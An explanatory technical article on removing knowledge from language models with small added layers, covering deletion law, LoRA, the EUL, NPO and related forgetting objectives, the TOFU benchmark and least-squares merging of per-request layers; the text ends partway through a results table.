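# Removing knowledge from language models repeatedly with small added layers

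## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Companies need it because people and rights holders ask for their data to be removed, and retraining a large model for each request costs far too much. One family of methods keeps the original model unchanged and trains a small added layer to produce the new behavior.

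A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. During training, a program measures how badly the model predicted each token in a text. This measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

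Most of what this process leaves in the weights is general, such as grammar or the usual structure of a film review, but some of it is verbatim text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so fully that the first few words of the first chapter were enough to extract a near-perfect copy of the whole book.

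Models have a limited capacity for this kind of storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, so any gain in prediction must come from memorizing the strings. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure carries over to a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model can store roughly 1/500 of a bit per token of training text. It can therefore memorize some passages nearly whole, but only a tiny share of its training text.

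A language model doesn't store each document in a separate part of its weights, so a document can't be removed the way a database record can, by deleting its row. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that a document can't simply be subtracted after training, because each update to the weights depends on all the updates before it. A document that the model saw early has therefore shaped every later step, and no efficient calculation recovers what the weights would have been without it.

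### Who asks for deletion, and why the requests keep coming

Privacy law is the usual motive for removing knowledge from a model. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, the grounds include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and erasure must follow "without undue delay". The checklist in *Right to erasure*, guidance from Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, gives organisations one month from receipt of a request to respond. The right is not absolute, and the EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities, found that some companies struggle to weigh it against other rights. The EDPB had chosen the subject for a coordinated check partly because people exercise this right often.

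A developer could lose a whole model over copyright. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues point out that a model that has memorized a book may itself count as one. Removing the book from the model seems a small loss by comparison. Hazardous content is different because usually no individual files a request. Instead, a developer decides that the model should not be able to help with, say, building a biological weapon. The developer then has to remove knowledge of a whole subject, using documents that cover only part of it.

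Requests of the first two kinds arrive one at a time, for as long as the model is in use. Handling such a sequence of deletion requests is called continual unlearning. A company can process requests in batches, as Bourtoule and colleagues allow, but it has to process each request within a month. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two resulting problems in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*. First, each round of unlearning makes the model somewhat less capable, and these losses add up. Second, the company may lose access to its training data when licences expire or privacy rules restrict its use, and most methods use that data to repair the damage.

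### What counts as forgetting

The forget set is the data that must be removed under a deletion request. The retain set is the data whose effect on the model should stay. In principle it is all the other training data, but in practice it is often a sample that developers use during unlearning to preserve the effect of the rest. After several requests, the relevant forget set is the union of all the forget sets so far. The base model is the original model, whose weights stay frozen when someone trains an added layer on top. The retrained model is trained again without the forget set and is the reference for judging the result.

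A model retrained without the forget set, the data to be removed, can still classify most of that data correctly. In *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, Chen and Yang (2023) took half a percent of the film reviews out of a sentiment classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. The new model still labelled 92.5 percent of the removed reviews correctly, compared with 100 percent before, because it had learned from the other reviews what praise and complaint look like. Good unlearning therefore removes only what the model could not have learned from the remaining data, and a model that gets everything in the forget set wrong has lost too much.

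Exact unlearning guarantees that no remaining component of the model was trained on the removed data. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore require that learning the data and then unlearning it yield the same distribution of models as never training on it. Nobody can confirm exactness by inspecting the finished weights, because the same data can produce different weights and different data can produce the same ones, so the guarantee has to come from the procedure. Retraining from scratch provides it. So does training separate models on separate shards of the data and retraining only the affected one, which takes less computation.

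Approximate unlearning drops the guarantee and aims only for a model that behaves like the retrained one. Nearly all unlearning work on large models is approximate. Researchers cannot repeat the original training of these models, so they need a substitute for the retrained model as well. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) create one in a common way. They fine-tune (briefly train further) one copy of a model on invented data, some to be forgotten and some to be retained, and fine-tune another copy on only the data to be retained. The second copy serves as the substitute.

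### Adapters and LoRA

An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen model, often less than one percent of the model's size. Early adapters were extra layers that every input had to pass through one after another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed two of these designs in *LoRA* and found that they made GPT-2 take 20 to 30 percent longer to process a single short input. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), sits beside an existing weight matrix and adds to its output.

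A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces W₀x + BAx. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 0.4 percent of the number in W₀. In general, a rank-r correction to a d × k matrix has r(d + k) parameters. But the rank-8 correction BA can act in only eight independent directions, whatever values training gives B and A.

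B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins, and training changes only A and B. A full model has many matrices like W₀, and developers choose which ones get an adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues added rank-4 adapters to two kinds of matrix and cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. An operator can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its original speed, then subtract BA later to recover W₀.

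An unlearning layer is an adapter trained to make the model forget a forget set. The forgetting comes from the training objective, and nothing in the adapter's structure is specific to it.

### Three objectives for forgetting

We write p for the probability that the model currently assigns to an answer in the forget set, and p₀ for the probability that the base model assigned to it.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the answer. This is the same as minimising log p, which has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the updates to the weights stay about as strong after the answer has become improbable as they were before. The model drifts until it produces gibberish on every subject, which they call catastrophic collapse.

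Their own method, negative preference optimization or NPO, minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ)

where β is a positive constant that the developer sets. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2pᵝ / (pᵝ + p₀ᵝ), which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer fades. With β = 1, an answer that has become ten times less likely gets a weight of about 0.18, and one that has become a hundred times less likely gets 0.02. As β approaches zero the damping disappears and gradient ascent returns. For a simple classifier Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

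In refusal training, the model learns by ordinary training to answer questions from the forget set with "I don't know". *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a hundred phrasings of this response. Gao and colleagues train a LoRA towards refusals or random answers in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that such models also tend to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Refusal is also a poor imitation of never having had the data, because a model retrained without the forget set would guess, fluently and wrongly, in the style of the answers it had learned. It may still be enough for a company that only wants to keep the information out of the output.

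Developers usually combine any of these with a retain term, which is the ordinary loss on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that a moderate retain term improved forgetting as well as retention. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts.

### TOFU and how to read its scores

The paper by Maini and colleagues also introduced TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Since the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning that the benchmark prescribes. The method being tested must then remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of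 the data. The benchmark measures what the model retains with questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts; *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the sizes of these sets as 400, 100 and 117 questions.

ROUGE measures word overlap with the correct answer. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. One reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". An answer that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" and copies the rest matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, although the genre is wrong. Because of this overlap, models score well above zero even before training on the invented authors. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning on them and 0.98 after, and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 and 0.87. An unlearned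 model with a ROUGE close to zero on the forget set has probably stopped producing sensible sentences.

Model utility combines nine scores into one number between 0 and 1. Maini and colleagues compute three scores on each of the three question sets that test knowledge the model should keep. These are ROUGE, the probability of the correct answer, and a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of false answers with that of a reworded true one. They then take the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which a single low score can reduce sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31. Model utility is a narrow measure because it uses only a few hundred questions, most of them about authors and none about mathematics or code. Measuring general capability, which is performance on broad tests unrelated to the deleted data, requires other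 benchmarks. TOFU measures forgetting with a statistical test against the retrained model.

As Maini and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark is also easier than real life in one respect, because it provides an exact forget set. A company that receives a removal request from a real person first has to find out what the model learned about them, and from which documents.

### Layers that suppress and layers that hold

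A small added layer can serve deletion in two opposite ways, and the word "unlearning" tends to blur them.

In the first case, the base model has already learned the data, and an unlearning layer suppresses it. Chen and Yang's method and Gao and colleagues' method both work this way. The layer changes the model's output but leaves the base weights frozen. Xu and colleagues object that the information therefore remains in the base model and may be reactivated. With LoRA, subtracting the added update BA restores the original model, including everything it had learned.

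In the second case, the base model is never trained on the data that may need to be deleted. The developer trains an adapter on that data, and the adapter stores what is learned. To delete the data, the developer discards the adapter. This is ordinary fine-tuning with careful records of which data each adapter was trained on. The deletion can be exact, provided that nothing else in the system was trained on the same data.

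Adapters have room for this. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained them on random tokens and measured 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model, somewhat less than full fine-tuning stores. At that rate, the 65,536 parameters above could hold between 16 and 28 kilobytes of arbitrary detail. Adapters on a model's attention matrices stored less than adapters of equal size on its feed-forward matrices, the other main kind. The researchers also planted two-digit secrets in the data for an ordinary task, and supervised training stored 92 percent of that information in the adapter.

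A holding layer works only if the developer separated the data before training on it, with some idea of what people might later ask to withdraw. If the data is already mixed into the base model, the developer can only retrain the model or suppress the knowledge.

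## How a small added layer learns to forget

Chen and Yang introduced the unlearning layer for language models in 2023, with a method called EUL. They tested it on T5, a text-to-text model from Google, after fine-tuning the model either to summarise chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset or to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Each simulated deletion request covered all the data connected with certain names, such as the reviews that mention an actor or the conversations in which a particular person speaks. The smallest requests covered 0.5 percent of the training data, or 100 of the 20,000 reviews for IMDB.

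### Where the layer sits

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of blocks that represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Within each block, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Chen and Yang add an unlearning layer after the feed-forward network to transform the vector before the rest of the model receives it. Training leaves T5's original weights frozen and changes only the unlearning layers, which make up 0.5 percent of the parameters, or about 15 million in the 3-billion-parameter version of T5.

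The added layer sits in series with the model's existing layers, as early adapters did, whereas LoRA runs in parallel with a weight matrix. Removing the layer restores the model's original computation.

In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put their adapter, UUE, in the same place because earlier research had found that feed-forward networks hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The adapter multiplies the vector by a square matrix that starts as the identity matrix, so it changes nothing until training begins. They also tested which blocks should get an adapter by having the small model Phi-1.5 forget 1 percent of the TOFU authors. With adapters in six middle blocks, ROUGE (word overlap with the correct answers) was 0.32 on the forget set and 0.92 on the retain set. Putting them in six early blocks instead lowered the retain score to 0.67, probably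 because a change made early passes through every later block. With adapters in six late blocks, the forget score was 0.66, so the model could still reproduce much of what it was supposed to forget.

### Four terms in one loss

EUL compares the original model with the same model after the unlearning layers are added, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model gives each possible output the probability P and the updated model gives it Q, the divergence is the sum of P · log(P/Q) over all outputs. It equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

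Training minimises this loss:

L = 0.8 · KL(retain) + 1.0 · task(retain) − KL(forget) − 0.2 · LM(forget)

The KL term on the retain set keeps the updated model's outputs close to the original's. The task term is the ordinary training loss on the same data, computed from the correct labels or summaries. The KL term on the forget set has a minus sign, so lowering the loss pushes the two models' outputs apart on the data in the request.

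The language-modelling term, LM, reverses part of T5's original training. Google trained T5 to fill in missing words, so Chen and Yang hide words in the forgotten texts, add the instruction "Predict the masked word", and train the layer to make the right words less likely. This is meant to stop someone from extracting a name by giving the model the rest of the sentence. Chen and Yang chose the three weights (0.8, 1.0 and 0.2) by trying five values for each.

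A review with two possible labels shows how the KL terms behave. Suppose the original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1. The divergence then depends on what the updated model predicts:

| Updated probability of "positive" | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 |

A drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29 to the loss if the review is in the retain set, and lowers the loss by 0.37 if it is in the forget set. The model is already undecided at 0.5, but for a forget-set review the loss keeps falling as the probability drops further, so it is much lower when the model is confidently wrong than when it is undecided.

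When the original model is almost certain of its answer, the divergence is approximately −log of the probability that the updated model gives that answer. Raising the divergence is then nearly the same as gradient ascent. T5 labelled all its training reviews correctly, so EUL's forget term was probably close to gradient ascent on many of them.

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of training an image classifier to match the original model on some data and diverge from it on the rest. They first tried divergence on the forget set alone, but accuracy on the retained data fell too. Adding the retain terms helped, but the loss then oscillated because the two goals required different changes to the same weights. They therefore alternated one epoch (a full pass) over the forget set with one over the retain set, and added some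 retain epochs at the end to repair any damage. Chen and Yang also alternate, starting with the retain set, and train for three or five epochs.

### What each term contributes

Chen and Yang removed parts of the loss in turn, using the smaller T5-base and a request to forget 0.5 percent of the IMDB reviews. The masked-word loss in the last column measures how hard it is for the model to recover hidden words from the forgotten reviews. It was 1.46 before unlearning.

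| Version | Test accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Masked-word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EUL | 93.0 | 100 | 65.7 | 1.78 |
| Without both KL terms | 91.4 | 100 | 90.8 | 1.75 |
| Without the task term | 91.0 | 97.4 | 67.4 | 1.78 |
| Without the language-modelling term | 92.4 | 99.0 | 69.0 | 1.50 |

Without the KL terms, the model still labels 90.8 percent of the forgotten reviews correctly, so these terms account for most of the change in its labels. But the experiment removes both terms at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the one that changes the model's outputs on the forget set from the effect of the one that preserves them on the retain set. The drop in test accuracy from 93.0 to 91.4 percent suggests that the retain-set term matters as well. Removing the task term lowers accuracy by two points on the test set and 2.6 on the retain set, even though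 the KL term still trains the model to match its old outputs on the retain set.

The masked-word column shows that a model can lose a review's label without losing its text. Without the language-modelling term, the model mislabels nearly a third of the forgotten reviews, yet their masked words are almost as easy to recover as before. Without the KL terms, the masked words are hard to recover but the model retains the labels. A developer who checks only the labels or only the text could therefore conclude that the data is gone when the other is still recoverable. These results come from one small model on one task, and some of the differences are only a point or two.

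### How much time it saves

For T5-base and the same 0.5 percent of IMDB, EUL took 1,200 seconds, 18 percent of the 6,685 seconds that retraining took. On SAMSum, EUL took 17,060 seconds, 61 percent of the 28,000 seconds for retraining. With the 3-billion-parameter T5, the shares rose to 34 percent on IMDB and 72 percent on SAMSum.

Training 0.5 percent of the parameters takes far more than 0.5 percent of the time needed to train them all, because the frozen network still has to process every text and the error signal has to pass back through it to reach the unlearning layers. EUL also goes through the retain set repeatedly. On IMDB that set is 199 times the size of the forget set, so nearly all of the computation probably goes into preserving what the model should retain.

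Sharded retraining, which redoes only the affected part of the training, took 1,580 seconds on the same IMDB request, only a third longer than EUL. It was slightly less accurate, though, and requires the operator to store many checkpoints. "Retraining" here means repeating the fine-tuning on IMDB or SAMSum, starting from Google's already trained T5. For data in a model's original training corpus, retraining would take far more computation, but the retain set would also be far larger.

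### Divergence without a limit

EUL's loss has no lowest value. In the film review example, every tenfold drop in the probability of "positive" adds about 2.07 to the divergence, however small the probability already is. The reversed language-modelling loss grows in the same way.

The training signal doesn't weaken either. The gradient on the model's output score for that review equals the gap between 0.9 and the current probability. The gap is 0.4 when the model is undecided and almost 0.9 when it is already confidently wrong, so training pushes hardest on the reviews that least need it. NPO's damping has the opposite effect, reducing the push on examples the model has already forgotten.

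Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, worked out what gradient ascent then does to the weights. Driving the loss towards infinity requires ever larger output scores, which are the product of the last layer's weights and its input activations. If the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit, and if the activations are unbounded, the gradients grow without limit at some steps. Instability in the last layer can then spread back to earlier layers.

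Their experiment trained a LoRA on Phi-1.5, using gradient ascent on 10 percent of the TOFU authors and ordinary training on the rest (the retain term). The retain term did not contain the gradients, which grew to around 100,000 over 1,000 steps. In their comparison, a LoRA trained this way damaged the model, lowering its utility from 0.52 to 0.28, but forgot very little, with the forget-set score falling only from 0.93 to 0.85.

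EUL never broke down like this in Chen and Yang's tests, where T5-base's test accuracy fell only from 93.2 to 93.0 percent after the deletion. But the forgetting stops when the training schedule ends, and nothing in the loss shows when it should stop. On IMDB, EUL forgot far more than the retrained classifier, which still gets most of the removed reviews right. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* that EUL forgot too little on TOFU.

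Kurmanji and colleagues had offered a way to choose the stopping point, which EUL does not include. They save the model after every epoch. At the end, they measure its error on fresh examples of the same kind as the forget set, which approximates the error of a model that never saw the deleted data. They go back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. They did this to protect privacy, because an unusually high error on an example can reveal that someone asked for its deletion.

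### Putting a limit on forgetting

Most of the later adapter methods build the stopping point into the objective. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, replaced gradient ascent with an inverted hinge loss:

1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

The loss always lies between 0 and 2. In the two-label example, it falls from 1.8 to 0.2 as the probability of "positive" goes from 0.9 to 0.1. When the probability reaches 0.001, the gradient on that label's score has fallen to 0.002. The loss also helps to keep sentences fluent, because it directs training towards one plausible replacement, whereas gradient ascent raises the scores of the whole remaining vocabulary. The loss alone was not enough, because a LoRA with the usual random start needed too many steps to forget. Cha and colleagues therefore start the adapter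 from the existing weights that matter most for the forget set.

A model trained with the inverted hinge loss still ends up confident in a wrong answer. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) aims for uncertainty instead. It measures the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and raises it only up to a chosen fraction of that maximum. Beyond that, the gradient for the token is zero. In the film review example, a fraction of 0.9 would stop the forgetting updates once the probabilities reached about 68 to 32. BLADE also changes how training alternates between retaining and forgetting. It takes several quick steps on the retain set before each small forgetting step, and it increases the weight on retention whenever the loss on retained data exceeds a set limit.

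A simpler change is to keep gradient ascent but cap it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a LoRA with an ascent objective that levels off at a constant. Other methods avoid ascent. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains the model towards a chosen target answer and measures its distance from that target with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69). Wuerkaixi and colleagues train the model to fit the forget set better, using a loss that cannot fall below zero, and then subtract the resulting change from the weights.

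Garg and colleagues kept the same loss but limited the adapter by passing every entry of the LoRA update through a sine function, so no entry can exceed 1 in size. On the same TOFU task, the gradients stayed between roughly 10 and 100, and model utility remained at 0.52. They also tested a LoRA without the sine function, trained to make its answers on the forget set as uncertain as possible. It kept the same utility and came fairly close to the limited adapter on TOFU's statistical test of forgetting. A better objective can apparently achieve much of the same effect as limiting the adapter.

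Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the limit, because they tried both kinds of objective in the same adapter. For each token of a forgotten answer, they compute a vector that would make the original answer more likely. The unlimited objective moves the adapter's output as far as possible from that vector. UUE moves it towards the vector's exact opposite. This gives the output a definite target, so the loss has a single lowest point, which a computer can find by solving a system of linear equations instead of training the adapter gradually. Both versions allow changes only in directions that the retained data hardly uses.

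On Phi-1.5, after a request to forget 1 percent of the TOFU authors, the unlimited version scored 0.71 on the forget set and UUE scored 0.32, compared with 0.44 for a retrained model. The unlimited version and UUE had almost the same retain scores, at 0.91 and 0.92. Here, the missing limit led to weak forgetting but not collapse. UUE's answers also have problems. When asked where one author was born, the model replied, "I can't reliably the birthplace."

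Some recent methods still use the older approach. *MAAT* (2026) applies gradient ascent to LoRA adapters, but adjusts the step where it conflicts with a KL term that protects the retained data, and repairs the adapter afterwards. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) maximises the divergence from the original model, as EUL does, but it updates selected layers of the model instead of adding an adapter.

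### Doing without labelled retained data

Two of EUL's four terms need retained data, and the task term also needs the correct answers. In Chen and Yang's experiments, the retain set was all the training data outside the request, with its labels. Cha and colleagues count this among the method's main limitations, and Gao and colleagues point out that retained data with accurate labels is scarce in practice. The requirement is also awkward for a privacy tool, because a company must keep everyone else's reviews or conversations to delete one person's.

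Labels are less of an obstacle for a model that only predicts the next token, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Choosing the texts is harder. Wang and colleagues combine examples similar to the forget set with general text from Wikipedia. When they used less Wikipedia text, forgetting hardly changed, and retention got worse only once the sample was much smaller. A developer may therefore not need the full training set, if the substitute covers enough of what the model should keep.

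Other methods use no retained data. Gao and colleagues train their LoRA towards refusals or random answers using only the forget set. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Rotation Control Unlearning*, arguing that a company cannot keep relying on a retain set as requests continue to arrive. Training towards a fixed answer also avoids unlimited divergence, because the loss cannot fall below zero. But without retained data, nothing in training shows the layer which answers to leave unchanged, so both methods add a separate detector that sets how strongly the layer acts on each input.

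## Merging the layers from separate requests

The training described so far handles one request. If the company then trains the same layer on the next request's forget set, the new training can undo part of the earlier deletion because it no longer uses the old forget set. Chen and Yang instead train a separate unlearning layer for each request, then fuse the layers into one with a calculation that needs no further training.

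### A least-squares merge

Take one position in the model where every request has its own unlearning layer. As the model processes the forget set of request i, a vector of d numbers reaches this position for each token. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Xᵢ. If the layer for request i multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ, its outputs on the forget set are XᵢWᵢ. The merged layer W should give nearly the same outputs on every forget set, so Chen and Yang choose the W that minimises

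Σ ‖XᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the requests and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. This is ordinary linear regression, with the hidden vectors as inputs and the old layers' outputs as targets. The derivative with respect to W is 2 Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ(W − Wᵢ). Writing Gᵢ for XᵢᵀXᵢ and setting the derivative to zero gives

(Σ Gᵢ) W = Σ GᵢWᵢ, and so W = (Σ Gᵢ)⁻¹ Σ GᵢWᵢ

Gᵢ is the d × d inner-product matrix of the request. Each diagonal entry is the sum of squares of one feature (one of the d numbers) over the forget set, and the other entries measure how strongly two features occur together. The merged layer is therefore a weighted average in which each old layer counts most in the directions its own forget set uses most.

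An example with two features and a single output shows the error that merging introduces. Let the first forget set consist of two tokens with the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the second of two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). Then G₁ = diag(4, 1) and G₂ = diag(1, 4), where diag denotes a diagonal matrix with the listed entries. Let W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1), so that each layer responds only to the feature that dominates its own forget set. The sum of the G's is diag(5, 5), the sum of the GᵢWᵢ is (4, 4), and the merged layer is (0.8, 0.8). The first layer gave outputs of 2 and 0 on its own two tokens, but the merged layer gives 1.6 and 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, and by symmetry it is the same for the second request.

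Now suppose the first forget set uses only the first feature and the second set uses only the second feature, so that G₁ = diag(4, 0) and G₂ = diag(0, 4). The merged layer is then (1, 1), which exactly reproduces the output of each old layer on its own forget set.

| Forget sets | Merge | Merged layer | Squared error for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Least squares | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.80 |
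| Overlapping | Sum | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Overlapping | Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Separate | Least squares | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Separate | Sum | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Separate | Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |

Merging the layers from two requests loses some of their effect when they change the same features in different ways. Plain averaging does so even when the features don't overlap, because it halves the effect of each layer. With fifty separate requests, averaging would leave each deletion at 2 percent of its strength.

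Real forget sets probably overlap a good deal, since two batches of film reviews share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This overlap does no harm where the layers change the model in the same way. A company can also train the layers from the start to act in different directions.

The formula doesn't include the retain set. In the example with separate forget sets, the merge has zero error, but it doubles the damage to retained text: a retained token with the vector (1, 1) gets an output of 1 from either old layer and 2 from the merged one.

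### The same formula in model merging

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) had derived the same formula in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*. Their method, RegMean, combines models that different organisations have trained on private data into one model that can do what each was trained to do. EUL instead uses the formula to merge layers trained to forget, and replaces the training data in Xᵢ with the forget sets. Jin and colleagues also note that the formula reduces to plain averaging when all the inner-product matrices are equal.

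How much the formula improves on plain averaging depends on the model. Jin and colleagues merged five emotion classifiers, each trained on a different kind of text. With RoBERTa-base, averaging scored 21.3 and RegMean 38.7, while the separate classifiers scored 51.0 on their own texts. With T5-base, averaging scored 39.5 and RegMean 40.3. EUL's sequence experiment also uses T5-base, and Chen and Yang do not compare their fusion with plain averaging, so the least-squares step may have contributed little to their result.

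### What the company has to store

To add a later request to the merge, a company needs Wᵢ and Gᵢ from the earlier requests, but not the deleted texts. The size of Gᵢ depends only on the width of the model. T5-base uses vectors of 768 numbers, so Gᵢ has 589,824 entries. Because Gᵢ is symmetric, only 295,296 of them need to be stored, which takes about 1.2 megabytes for each position with an unlearning layer. At a width of 4,096, each position would take about 34 megabytes.

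The storage required need not grow with the number of requests, because the formula uses only two totals, Σ Gᵢ and Σ GᵢWᵢ. The company can add each new request's terms to these totals and then discard its layer. Most methods for merging LoRAs don't allow this because, as *Merge before Forget* (2025) points out, they generally assume that all the adapters are available at once. The order of the requests also doesn't affect the totals, as long as each layer is trained independently of the others.

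Running totals make it harder to reverse a single deletion, such as one made by mistake, because the company would need to have kept that request's Gᵢ and GᵢWᵢ in order to subtract them. The same subtraction would also remove a layer that stores data rather than suppressing it. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* develops merging for that purpose and groups models into clusters to make exact deletion efficient.

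EUL stores the matrix instead of the data, which Chen and Yang present as a privacy advantage. But the matrix is computed from the deleted data, and the company has to keep it, either separately or as part of a total, for as long as it expects more requests. Jin and colleagues warn that such matrices may reveal information about the training data, and they leave it to others to measure how much. If the data were a single token with vector x, the matrix would be xxᵀ, from which anyone could recover x up to its sign. Summing over thousands of tokens makes each vector much harder to recover, but someone who obtains the running total from before and after a request can subtract one from the other to isolate that request's matrix.

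*Closed-form merging of parameter-efficient modules for Federated Continual Learning* (Salami, Buzzega and colleagues, 2024) reduces the exposure by sharing only the diagonal of each matrix, which also cuts the storage from d² numbers to d. The merge then only reweights each feature separately and ignores how features occur together. Jin and colleagues describe this as similar to plain averaging.

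### When the formula breaks down

The sum of the G's has an inverse only if the hidden vectors from all the requests together span all d directions. If the only request has G = diag(4, 0), the second entry of W can take any value without changing the error. A 1 percent request on IMDB has 200 reviews of up to 128 tokens. That gives at most 25,600 vectors, which is probably enough to span 768 directions. A request to delete one sentence of 20 tokens gives at most 20 vectors, which is too few.

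The usual remedy in regression is to add a small constant to the diagonal. For a LoRA, this sets the update to zero in directions that no forget set uses. EUL's layer sits in series with the model, so the company should instead pull W towards the identity matrix, which lets those directions pass through unchanged. *RegMean++* (2025) describes a related penalty that keeps the merged weights close to the separate ones.

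Jin and colleagues instead shrink all the off-diagonal entries, which guarantees an inverse as long as every feature is active in some request. Without this shrinking, merges of two T5-base or DeBERTa models broke down in practice. Multiplying the entries by 0.9 was enough to prevent this, but for several T5-base models the best factor was 0.1, which is close to ignoring those entries. Chen and Yang's formula has no such factor, though a small added layer may be easier to merge than a whole model.

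The derivation also assumes that an unlearning layer is a single linear map. Chen and Yang call theirs an adapter, and a typical adapter has two thin matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The layer's size also suggests this design. A full 768 × 768 matrix in each of T5-base's 24 blocks would take about 6 percent of the model's parameters, but EUL trains only 0.5 percent, so the layer is either narrow or present in only a few blocks. The code's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Efficient_Unlearning*, gives a command that merges a folder of weights but doesn't explain how the merge handles a nonlinearity.

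The natural solution is the one Jin and colleagues use for whole transformers. They apply the formula to each linear layer separately, using an inner-product matrix computed from that layer's own inputs, and average all other weights. The result is only approximate because merging the first matrix changes the inputs to the second, which then differ from those used in the calculation. The same mismatch occurs from one block to the next.

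A LoRA has no nonlinearity, but its update is a product of two unknown matrices, B and A. Salami and colleagues tried to solve for both at once and found infinitely many solutions. One reason is that doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged. They therefore keep one matrix fixed and identical in all the adapters while merging the other. To combine adapters from successive tasks, they compute each BA and apply the formula to the full products. The result can have a higher rank than any single adapter, so it may no longer fit into a LoRA of the original size. They tested this on learning new classes but not on deletion.

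### Five deletions from IMDB

Chen and Yang tested fusion on T5-base with five forget sets, each containing 1 percent of the IMDB training data. They deleted between one and five sets in every possible order and averaged the results. One version of EUL trained the same unlearning layer again for each request, and the other trained separate layers and fused them. They give exact figures for one order: set 2, then set 1, then set 3. The first number in each cell is accuracy on the test set.

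| Method | After set 2 | After sets 2 and 1 | After sets 2, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 92.7 / 91.4 | 92.5 / 90.8 | 91.3 / 90.0 |
| Sharded retraining | 92.2 / 90.4 | 92.0 / 87.8 | 91.2 / 85.8 |
| One reused layer | 93.0 / 64.6 | 92.1 / 64.8 | 91.0 / 64.2 |
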